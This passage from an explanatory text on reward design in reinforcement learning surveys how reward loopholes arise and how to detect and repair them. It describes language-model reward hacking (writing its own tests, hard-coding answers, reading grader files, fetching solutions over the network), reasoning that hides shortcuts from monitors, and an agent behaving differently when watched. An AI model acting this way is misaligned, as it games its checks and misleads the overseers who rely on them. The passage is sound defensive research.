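Two other results complicate the apparent conclusion that a loophole slowed the car by a full second. When Evans and colleagues rewarded progress along the line instead, the same change of line slowed the car from 8.5 seconds to 9.6. With obstacles on the track, the car that kept to the centre completed 99.9% of its laps, while the faster car completed 94.3%. A designer who cares more about finishing than about saving 0.6 seconds a lap might reasonably prefer the centre line.

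### What tuning removes

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the autonomous driving research they reviewed. They suggest that trial and error may explain this, since designers who watch their agents and adjust the rewards would probably catch any catastrophic exploit before publication. All eight teams that described their design process to them had used trial and error.

The same tuning leaves many subtle loopholes in place, because a designer stops adjusting the reward function when the behaviour looks satisfactory. Suppose 100 draft reward functions include 30 with a blatant loophole and 30 with a subtle one, and tuning catches 95% of the blatant loopholes but only 10% of the subtle ones. On average, 1.5 blatant loopholes and 27 subtle ones survive, so about 95% of the remaining loopholes are subtle. The lack of circling cars in published work is therefore weak evidence that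 its reward functions are sound.

Tuning a reward can also replace an obvious problem with a subtle one. Jaritz and colleagues saw a car sliding along a guard rail and added a penalty to prevent this, but the penalty also kept the car from taking the best line through a bend.

### The reward's limit and the learner's limit

An agent may also stay in the middle of the road because it has learned poorly. In the invented example, an agent that laps in 63 seconds has reached the better of the two returns if w = 1, but if w = 0.5, it has missed a racing line whose return is higher by one. The lap time is the same in both cases, but a better algorithm would help only if w = 0.5. With w = 1, the designer could spend months on larger networks and longer training without improving the lap time.

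The two causes often occur together, as in Jaritz and colleagues' explanation. Evans and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much each slows an agent. Their network adjusted the steering of a conventional program that followed the line of least steering and, on its own, took 7.2 seconds on an empty track. The network could have matched that time by leaving the steering alone, but all the learned agents kept away from the track's edges to some degree, even when the reward encouraged them to follow the faster line. The best took 8.5 seconds. The agent with the centre-line penalty was 2.3 seconds slower than the conventional program. Changing its reference line made it one second faster, and the remaining 1.3 seconds look more like a failure to learn.

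People can make this mistake about whole families of methods. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) flew a racing drone through a series of gates to compare reinforcement learning with optimal control, which calculates actions from a mathematical model of the machine. The learned policy earned reward for progress through the gates. One of the optimal control methods planned a fast trajectory and then tried to follow it. On a real drone, the learned policy succeeded in 85% of its runs, while this optimal control method crashed immediately after launch.

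Reinforcement learning found better solutions than the conventional controller because of its objective, not because it was the better optimiser. Song and colleagues tested this by training a policy on the controller's own objective, which was to stay close to the planned trajectory. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than the controller did. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to follow the trajectory and another to maximise progress. In a more realistic simulator than the one used for training, the first policy failed, but the second still passed every gate.

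Both policies flew well in the simpler simulator, so a designer who tested only there would have had no reason to question the objective. The experiment also required a second objective that measured the real task more directly. Without one, the minimal-change test can still help, but only if someone can produce a better trajectory to score.

### When a small loophole grows

A subtle loophole may become obvious with more training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train agents for longer after settling on a reward function than while adjusting it. The final agent would therefore have more time to find exploits than the agents whose behaviour persuaded the designer that the reward was satisfactory.

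In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the effects of flawed rewards change as agents become more capable. Their nine flawed reward functions, cited earlier as evidence that not every flaw leads to hacking, covered traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing over too small an area. For each function, they trained neural networks of different sizes on the flawed reward and scored them on the true one. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

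In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell abruptly at some size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The clearest example involves cars joining a motorway. The true objective included a short average journey time, but the flawed reward measured average speed instead. Smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

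Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, the 19 travel at 25 metres per second and the newcomer at 20, for an average of 24.75. If it stops, the 19 travel at 30 and it travels at 0, for an average of 28.5. Stopping raises the average speed by 15% and so earns a higher reward, even though the waiting car never arrives. A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of this.

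The fifth case had no sudden change. The reward for an insulin-dosing agent measured the patient's health risk, while the true objective was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall. An observer would have seen the patient's health improve and would have had to check the treatment costs to find the problem.

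Training length, like network size, is a kind of capability that mattered. Pan and colleagues tested a flawed reward in Riverraid that penalised jerky movement too little. Larger networks did no worse with it, but as training lengthened, the true reward first rose with the flawed one and then fell. A designer who checked only early in training would have seen no sign that the two rewards diverged.

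A strong correlation between the two rewards gives little protection either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation from 30 runs of each policy they checked, and it was strongly positive in most cases, even where larger networks exploited the flaw. It was lower after training than before, but still high. Only the motorway task with the average-speed reward had a negative correlation. The correlation covers only runs that a policy already produces, and those runs may not include the exploit.

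The evidence is limited to nine constructed flaws, and four of them did no harm as the networks grew. One of these encouraged a Riverraid agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored higher in the ordinary game. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a workshop version of their work on hackability, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) warn that exploitation can begin suddenly, but remark that people had so far usually been able to avoid it in practice, with some care.

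### Predicting when an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) follows the growth of an exploit step by step in small language models trained on programming exercises. Each run had one deliberate loophole. In most runs, the model could write its own tests and pass those instead of the real ones. In the rest, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples shown in the exercise. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed either the real tests or the weaker check earned 3 more.

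They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. If H(t) is the share of hacks at step t, the onset is

t₅₀ = the smallest t for which H(t) ≥ 0.5.

Before the onset, the exploit can be so rare that a person reading a few answers would probably miss it.

The training algorithm, GRPO, can amplify even a very rare exploit because it scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same exercise. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard exercise and all of them compile, but 15 fail and one uses the loophole. The exploit gets a reward of 3.5, nearly four standard deviations above the average of about 0.69, so training reinforces it strongly. If eight of the other 15 answers had been correct, the exploit would have been only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average.

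This fits a finding by Deng and colleagues that putting the easy exercises first, a common practice, made the exploit start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard exercises late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

Sampling more answers per exercise also made the onset earlier. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 answers, a training step with 256 answers has a 23% chance of including it, and a step with 1,024 answers has a 64% chance.

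How often a model exploits the loophole before training is a poor predictor of when exploitation sets in. Some models that exploited it more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. In the runs where models could hard-code the examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate.

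#### The simulator

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, to predict the onset without running the full training. For each exercise, it stores the probabilities that the model's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real training runs, including how reinforcing a hack on one exercise affects the others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onsets.

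A simulator fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the median onset in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up. The simulator also ranked the set-ups better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the five-run estimates. The ten small runs together used about as much computing as three of the large ones.

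The margin was much smaller for predicting unusually early onsets, where the average error score was 0.079 for the simulator and 0.083 for the five real runs. One of the eight set-ups had an error of exactly zero under both methods. Its runs probably never reached the halfway point, since Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as the onset for runs that didn't. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error on the median is 12.9%.

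Deng and colleagues used the simulator's predictions to choose four orders for the exercises, then trained real models using those orders. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest correct answers before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because one of the standard orders put the exercises most prone to hacking first, which few designers would do on purpose.

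The models were small, and the experiments covered only two loopholes. The count of hacks also covers more than bad solutions, since it includes working code that came with a test too weak to catch errors. More importantly, the method needs a detector that can label each answer as a hack or not. Deng and colleagues could write one because they had added the loopholes themselves. A designer who hasn't noticed a loophole has no such labels to fit the simulator to.

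## Methods for finding loopholes

The minimal-change test starts from a suspicious behaviour, and a forecast like SimHack's requires a loophole that somebody has already identified. Designers can find suspicious behaviour in several ways, ranging from keeping a second score, which takes very little effort, to running calculations inside a trained model.

### Keeping a second score

A designer who measures performance separately from the return may see the two diverge when an agent finds a loophole. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea in a set of small test tasks. Each task has a reward function that the agent learns from and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the researchers wanted.

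In one task, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The agent can push the box in its way but can't pull it. The performance function is the reward minus 10 if the box ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out. Suppose a 5-step route leaves the box in a corner and a 7-step route doesn't. The shorter route earns more reward, 45 compared with 43, but its performance is only 35, while the longer route's is 43. Someone watching might see nothing wrong, because the agent still reaches the goal.

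Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden performance function in the tasks where it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this because they had given the agents no way to learn about the difference. They had planted each flaw and written a performance function to match. They point out that a real designer's performance function usually exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants.

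For ordinary projects, Knox recommends a version in which the designer first writes a reward function without hints, then adds any hints as a separate function. During training, the designer plots both the true return and the shaped return (the true return plus the hints). Knox calls this an "overfit" plot. The usual overfit plot shows a model's score on its training data continuing to improve while its score on new data gets worse.

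| Shaped return | True return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The hints are helping, though the agent may still end up below its best possible performance |
| Rises | Stays flat | The agent has not yet succeeded at the task, or it is collecting hints instead of doing it |
| Rises | Falls | The agent is giving up true reward to collect hints |
| Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls | The agent is not learning, or has stopped |

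The circling bicycle would produce the results in the second row, and the designer would have to train it longer or look at its route to tell which explanation is right. With potential-based hints, the two expected returns should always differ by the same amount if the designer discounts both correctly and the starting states don't change. If the difference changes, the designer has probably made a mistake in the formula, such as giving the final state a potential other than zero.

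The plot can't reveal a flaw in the true reward, because exploiting that flaw raises both curves. It can also miss a hint that only limits performance. In the invented racing example, where a penalty for leaving the centre line adds three seconds to each lap, both returns rise as the car learns. The curves move apart only if the agent finds the faster line first and then abandons it.

A designer without a complete true reward function can still track one outcome that matters. *Don't Click That* (2026), on helping web-browsing agents resist deceptive pages, compared its full reward with a simpler one based only on confidence. The pass rates were comparable, so tracking them alone would not have shown that fatal errors were more frequent with the simpler reward (12.37%) than with the full one (9.75%).

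### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can also look for loopholes without training an agent on the reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or of policies that produce different trajectories by chance. The designer ranks the same set by expected return and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

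σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement.

They apply it to Knox's three drives and the policy that sometimes crashes, which make six pairs. The returns reverse only one pair, ranking that policy above staying parked, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The corridor's original reward function scores much lower. A person would rank walking straight to the goal first, entering on step 99 second and never entering last, but their returns are 5, 52 and 52, respectively. This reverses two pairs and ties the third, so σ = −2/√(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82.

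Adding potential-based hints doesn't change the coefficient if the two items in each pair have the same starting states, so these harmless hints don't worsen a reward function's score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the method with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid game in which an agent must eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions after seeing a ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they rated the work as considerably less demanding with it. They also appeared to work faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and didn't account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. The researchers had produced the "expert"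 ranking from the game's own performance measure, so the study didn't test how mistakes in human rankings affect the method.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns for a sample of 15 pairs, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final reward functions touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, both averages are very uncertain (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points). Setting the weights was still laborious, as participants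 changed them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

The method can only find errors that affect the trajectories in the sample. In the grid game, scores from 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200, but the 2025 paper warns that a sample from one part of a task may not reveal errors elsewhere. It suggests collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. However, these agents may not find exploits that require long training.

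A reward function with a high score can also have a serious loophole. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and if the reward function reverses one of them, σ is (65 − 1)/66 ≈ 0.97. If that pair compares finishing the task with an exploit that earns more than anything else, training will still lead to the exploit. The designer therefore needs to check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

### Removing one reward term at a time

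If a reward function is a sum of several terms, the designer can run an ablation by removing one term, training a new agent and comparing the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component while everything else stays the same. A sensitivity analysis changes a term's weight instead of removing the term, and shows how much the result depends on that weight.

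Results can be hard to interpret when an agent must do more than one job well. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used five reward terms to train a small language model to call software tools, then retrained it with each term set to zero in turn. Removing the term for the quality of the model's inputs to the tools lowered one benchmark score by 4.2 points but raised another. The paper attributes the rise to the model going back to calling tools more aggressively. A designer who used only the second benchmark would have concluded that the term was harmful.

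Removing a reward term can open a loophole as well as close one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a tool-using model trained without its auxiliary reward terms collapsed into calling tools excessively. The experiment removed all of these terms at once, and the tests that removed them one at a time were not all finished, so the result doesn't show which term had prevented the behaviour.

How a reward term combines with the others can matter more than whether it is present. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model used tools to judge long answers. Without a reward for choosing the right tools, it avoided tools and its judgements got worse. Doubling that reward made no significant difference. But when the model could earn it even after a wrong judgement, the model began reward hacking, probably because good tool use alone earned so much.

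An ablation alone doesn't distinguish a loophole from a failure to learn. For example, the rally car's distance penalty helped it learn but also limited its speed. Scoring the agents trained with and without the penalty under the full reward function helps distinguish the two. If the agent trained with the penalty is slower but has the higher return, the penalty has created a loophole. If its return is also lower, the agent has failed to find a better line.

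Two terms can also hide each other's effects. If one penalises distance from the centre of the track and another penalises closeness to the edge, the car may still stay in the middle when the designer removes only one of them. The number of training runs needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of terms. Even removing five terms one at a time, with three runs for each version, takes 18 runs, including three with the full reward. If the loophole comes from something the reward function leaves out, there is no term to remove.

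### Searching for exploits before training

Developers can also assign an AI agent to look for exploits before another model trains on the tasks. The technology company Xiaomi did this for its MiMo-V2.6 language models. Much of their training consisted of programming tasks that rewarded code for passing automated tests. In bug-repair tasks, models often found the published fix instead of working one out, according to Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

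The developers first removed files that could reveal solutions and restricted network access. They then gave a "hack agent" examples of earlier exploits and had it look for these and new ones. It found many that the developers had never seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments.

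This search needs tasks that an agent can run, an agent good enough to exploit them, and a clear idea of what counts as cheating. It produces working demonstrations before training has reinforced the behaviour, and these are stronger evidence than a suspicious line in a reward function.

Xiaomi also checked the tests using solutions from a coding agent that wasn't trying to cheat. The agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent compared its own assessment of each solution with the test result. A wrong solution that passes may mean the tests miss a requirement, and a correct one that fails may mean they check for something not stated in the task.

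Monitoring was still needed after the search, because a model may discover new shortcuts as it learns. Xiaomi continued its audits during training, and on many of the programming tasks a grader set the reward to zero for confirmed cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. At about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2% would be about 500. The search alone can't explain the low rate, because the zero rewards also discouraged exploits. The rate also excludes undetected cheating.

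Another company, General Reasoning, later used Xiaomi's programming tasks in its own training and found that 519 of the 2,698 still contained the finished solution. The tasks may not have gone through the same screening, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the hack agent.

### Auditing runs during training

General Reasoning found loopholes mainly by examining its own model's attempts. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, the researchers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They looked for events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results, and for sessions lost to technical faults. They searched the records for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with identical scores, and reconstructed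 what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted.

The audits led to 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, which hold the code that defines the tasks. The table gives the classes of fault that Zarov and colleagues list as reward hacks. Some environments had more than one.

| Fault | What the agent could do | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Read the answer or details of the hidden tests in feedback or error messages | 60 |
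| Recoverable solutions | Find an existing solution in files, project history or online | 14 |
| Delegation | Submit a program that passes its work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Lookup tables | Store the right outputs for known inputs | 2 |
| Constant answers | Earn much of the score by always giving the same answer | 16 |
| Reward design | Earn more by, for example, making more tool calls | 11 |

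Many of the 305 fixes dealt with other problems, including crashes and tasks that were impossible to pass, so the total is not a count of loopholes. Most of the faults in the table are in the environment or the grader rather than in the rule for assigning rewards.

Identical scores across sessions were a clue to a loophole. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended on the same score, which an agent could earn by reporting an error for every input. This score was 75% of the best score without the loophole.

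A designer can find some loopholes before training by scoring trivial strategies. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that constant answers, empty answers and doing nothing all earn roughly zero. Random guessing is also worth checking. One of their graders multiplied the success rate on valid test cases by the success rate on invalid ones. Always answering "valid" earned 1 × 0 = 0, but tossing a coin earned 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. They calculated that a coin-tossing program would score about 12,200 on the whole task, while a partial but genuine solution scored 1,500.

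Many classes of fault were first found in training sessions rather than in code reviews. Audits therefore find exploits that a designer didn't think of, but only after the model has had a chance to learn from them. One round of checks is also not enough. After the researchers removed solutions from one environment's project history, 24 of 66 sessions obtained them over the network instead. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

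An exploit that leaves no unusual action or score is much harder to catch. In a cricket-betting task, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues say this is consistent with the model having memorized results during its earlier training. Each bet looked ordinary, so the researchers could notice the pattern only by comparing the average win rate with the market's figure.

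### Signals inside the model

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. This fails if the model uses a shortcut but writes a plausible solution. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method that looks for such cases in the model's internal calculations. GRIFT needs access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

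For each response, GRIFT calculates a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would make that response more likely. To save computation, it uses small sets of parameters added to five layers of the model and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. It then sorts the fingerprints into two groups by similarity. A judge (a strong language model in the experiments) inspects the 16 most typical responses in each group and decides which group contains the cheating. GRIFT scores every other response by which group's centre it is nearer.

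Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three datasets. They put a disguised clue to the answer in the prompts for mathematics problems from Big-Math and programming problems from APPS. They counted a response as cheating if it was right with the true clue but wrong with a false one. The detection tests used 1,498 mathematics problems and 2,297 programming problems.

The third dataset, AR-LSAT, contains multiple-choice logic questions, and the researchers used 730 of them for detection. They didn't plant a loophole in this dataset because the small set of possible answers is already one. A model that can't solve a question with five options will guess correctly about one time in five. When it does, training reinforces the whole response, including the faulty reasoning. A model may also learn to favour whichever option is most often correct in the training data. In either case, the final answer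 looks the same as one the model worked out, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning supported it.

The evaluation used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For example, if 100 responses are cheating and a detector flags 100 responses, 80 of them correctly, its F1 score is 80%. The comparison methods were CoT-Monitor, in which another language model reads the reasoning, and TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points and tests whether the model can already give the right answer.

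On the logic questions, GRIFT scored around 80%, TRACE about 60% and CoT-Monitor about 40%. On programming, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. On mathematics, GRIFT worked from the earliest checkpoints (saved versions of the model), where TRACE reached at most 53% and CoT-Monitor 43%. The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, because the other two methods don't involve inspecting any examples. The logic scores also measure agreement with GPT-5, which may have misjudged some of the reasoning.

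GRIFT's score fell once more than 90% of responses were cheating, because its sorting method tends to make groups of similar size. This tendency may also be a problem when cheating is very rare, though the tests focused on the stage when it was common but not yet dominant. The method always produces two groups, even if every response is honest, and in that case whoever inspects the examples has to recognise that the difference between the groups is harmless.

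### How the methods cope with subtle loopholes

These clues were invisible in the text, but a model trained with them truly solved only 5.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 48.4% for a model trained without them. The only evidence of a subtle loophole is how much better the agent could have done the task. The example of the car that laps in 63 seconds instead of 60 illustrates what each method would need in order to find such a loophole.

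| Method | What it would need to reveal the lost three seconds |
|---|---|
| Second score | A reference time close to 60 seconds, since falling lap times look like success |
| Comparing rankings | A lap on the faster line in the sample, and a person or clock able to tell it apart |
| Removing a term | An agent that learns the faster line without the centre-line penalty |
| Search before training | Instructions to look for slower laps with higher returns, as well as for outright cheating |
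| Auditing runs | An auditor who knows how a good driver takes the bends |
| Gradient fingerprints | Laps of both kinds, and someone who recognises the slower kind as the problem |

When a hint causes the loss, the most promising method is removing a term from the reward function and retraining the agent, because the retrained agent can supply the better example itself. The other methods mostly depend on someone providing that example.

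Xiaomi found subtle loopholes in programming tasks by auditing two groups of models, one trained with a grader that compared several solutions to the same task and one trained without it. The audits, done from a maintainer's viewpoint, found that the models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and added code for situations that might never arise. These habits made the code more likely to pass its tests but harder to maintain. The models trained with the grader tended to make smaller, more precise changes. A search for stolen solutions would have missed this difference because it would have found nothing wrong with either group.

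### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against loopholes it was likely to detect. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward function has a blatant loophole, and a search would find such a loophole 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 17% (0.1/0.6). If the designer also starts with a 50% chance of a subtle loophole, which the search would find only 10% of the time, that chance falls only to about 47% (0.45/0.95).

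The number of sessions an auditor checks also matters. If 1% of sessions contained an exploit, an auditor with a perfect detector would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 independent sessions, so 300 clean sessions are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. If the detector caught only half of the exploits, that chance would rise to 22%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, each of Xiaomi's training steps would contain 25 exploits that training could reinforce.

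The result also applies only to the agent as it was during the search, not to one with more training, a larger network or a different algorithm. Leike and colleagues add that a capable agent could behave well in tests and differently in use. In one of their tasks, the agent can tell whether a supervisor is present and is punished for crossing a certain cell only when one is. A designer who tested the agent only with the supervisor present would not learn how it behaves when the supervisor is absent.

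No search can show that the reward function ranks every policy correctly, since almost every imperfect reward function ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. But a designer can measure how well the search works by planting known loopholes and counting how many it finds, much as Wang and colleagues did with their hidden clues. If it finds eight out of ten, 80% is a reasonable first estimate of its detection rate for loopholes of that kind. The estimate will be too high for real loopholes that are harder to find than the planted ones.

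## Repairing a reward function once a loophole is found

A designer who has confirmed a loophole might try adding hints, and a reader might take the sentence that Knox and colleagues dropped from their paper as suggesting this. In the corridor, potential-based hints would not fix the loophole, because pacing would still earn more reward than finishing. With discounting, a large enough bonus for entering the goal would stop the pacing, but that bonus changes which policy is best, so it is a revision of the reward function rather than a hint.

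Knox and colleagues recommend removing whatever in the reward function encourages the loophole. The claim that a loophole calls for shaping is wrong if shaping means harmless hints. If it means any change to the reward function, the claim is usually true but doesn't help the designer decide what to change.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The cause of the loophole determines what to remove and whether removing it is enough. The table combines repairs that Knox and colleagues suggest for their checks with the environment repairs from earlier examples.

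| Cause | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A hint that the agent can learn without | Remove it | A penalty for changing lanes |
| A hint that the agent needs in order to learn | Replace it with a potential-based one | The bicycle's reward for approaching the goal |
| A missing outcome | Add it | Passenger comfort |
| A measure of the wrong thing | Replace the measure | Average speed used in place of journey time |
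| A real outcome with the wrong weight | Correct the weight | A collision penalty that is too mild |
| Two terms that count the same outcome | Separate them | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
| A fault in the environment | Fix the environment | StarCraft units that walk out of bounds |
| A learner that stopped short | Keep the reward function and improve the learning | The corridor with a potential of the wrong sign |

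In the invented racing example, a penalty with a weight of 1 on distance from the centre line gives the 63-second lap a return of −63 and the 60-second lap a return of −64, so the slower lap scores higher. Removing the penalty puts the faster lap ahead by 3, but the car may then have trouble learning to stay on the road. A designer can instead replace the penalty with potential-based shaping, using minus the distance from the centre as the potential. Without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to zero over a lap that ends where it began, so the faster lap is still ahead by 3.

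Reducing the hint's weight is less satisfactory, because its correct weight in the true objective is zero. In the version of the example with many possible lines, a weight of 0.3 still made the car 0.12 seconds slower per lap.

A real outcome has a correct weight, which the designer can work out from the risk people would accept. In Knox's example, arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. If q is the chance of a crash, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 10(1 − q) = 50q, which gives q = 1/6. If people would accept only one crash in 10,000 drives, the penalty has to be 10 × 0.9999/0.0001 = 99,990.

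Knox and colleagues made a similar calculation for nine published driving rewards, one of them for a racing game. Even the strictest would score driving above parking for a car with 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

If a reward function leaves out an outcome that matters, it needs a new term for that outcome. For example, if the function measures progress but not comfort, a car may accelerate and brake harshly because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Designers may not be able to list every outcome that matters, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a general penalty for an agent's impact on its surroundings. Knox and colleagues warn that such a penalty may have some of the same problems as shaping.

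Overlapping terms need more care because deleting one can remove something useful. A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car, but only the penalty covers injuries, and only the bill covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair bill already includes it.

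If a loophole depends on a fault in the training environment that won't exist when the agent is in use, the designer should normally fix the environment. Penalizing one exploit of a simulator bug leaves the bug open to other exploits.

### When added rewards help

Designers sometimes get good results by adding a reward after watching an agent go wrong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this with agents that play Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents use a list of the objects on the screen and relations between them, such as distances, and choose actions with a human-readable decision tree. A designer can therefore see what an agent is responding to and write extra rewards in terms of the same objects.

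In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, and agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving along the route to the joey. On each floor, the agent earned reward for moving in the right direction and lost the same amount for moving back. It also earned a smaller reward for climbing. Agents trained with the added reward had a level-completion score of 100%, while agents trained without it did not complete the levels.

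I find no report of a new loophole in Kangaroo, but the reward depends on the level's layout. The rewarded direction alternates from floor to floor, so if two floors were connected at both ends, an agent could run right along one and left along the other, and earn reward on every lap.

It is also unclear how much of the original problem was due to a loophole. Delfosse and colleagues say that punching monkeys earns more in total than rescuing the joey, but their guided agents averaged 4,050 points and their unguided ones 2,777. If these are the game's own points, as the comparison with human scores suggests, the unguided agents were also doing worse by the original reward, and at least part of the problem was poor learning. Guidance is a reasonable remedy for that. However, the new reward may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the researchers also removed some of the guided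 agents' inputs and several of their actions, including moving while pressing the fire button.

Skiing is a clearer example of a repair that caused a loophole. The game subtracts 3 to 7 points at every step as a time penalty and gives a large reward at the end based on the number of gates passed. An agent can't easily connect that final reward with the gates it passed. Unguided agents averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098.

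Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The appendix's formula depends on the skier's current position, so a skier in a good position earns the reward again at every step. The main text's formula instead uses the change in distance, so it would not keep rewarding a stationary skier.

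The researchers then added a reward for downhill speed. With both rewards, the agents averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for human players. This closed about 83% of the gap between random and human play.

The speed reward may not work with other weights. As in the highway example, it adds up to about the same total on every complete run. Suppose that total is 500 and a good position earns 1 per step. Ignoring the game's own rewards and any discounting, a skier who descends in 300 steps earns at most 800, while one who stops between the flags for 1,000 steps earns 1,000.

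In Pong, the researchers removed an input instead of changing the reward. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, with a 99.6% correlation between their vertical positions, and agents had learned to watch the paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, these agents played no better than at random. As in CoinRun, the reward function was correct, but the agents had learned to rely on something that only coincided with success. Agents trained without seeing the opponent could play with it visible or hidden.

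### Patching by trial and error

The Skiing repair followed a common pattern, in which the designer watches the agent, changes the reward and watches again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

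Knox and colleagues object that the designer is changing the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. The repaired reward function may work only with the algorithm, settings and training length that the designer happened to use. For instance, the learner paces in the corridor when its discount factor is 0.99 but not when it is 0.5.

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's success depends on the learner. They used Hungry-Thirsty, a version of the grid game from the study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Food is in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. True performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

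A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true measure is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 alternatives with Q-learning, training ten agents for each reward function and setting. They then ranked the reward functions by how long the agents had gone without hunger during training.

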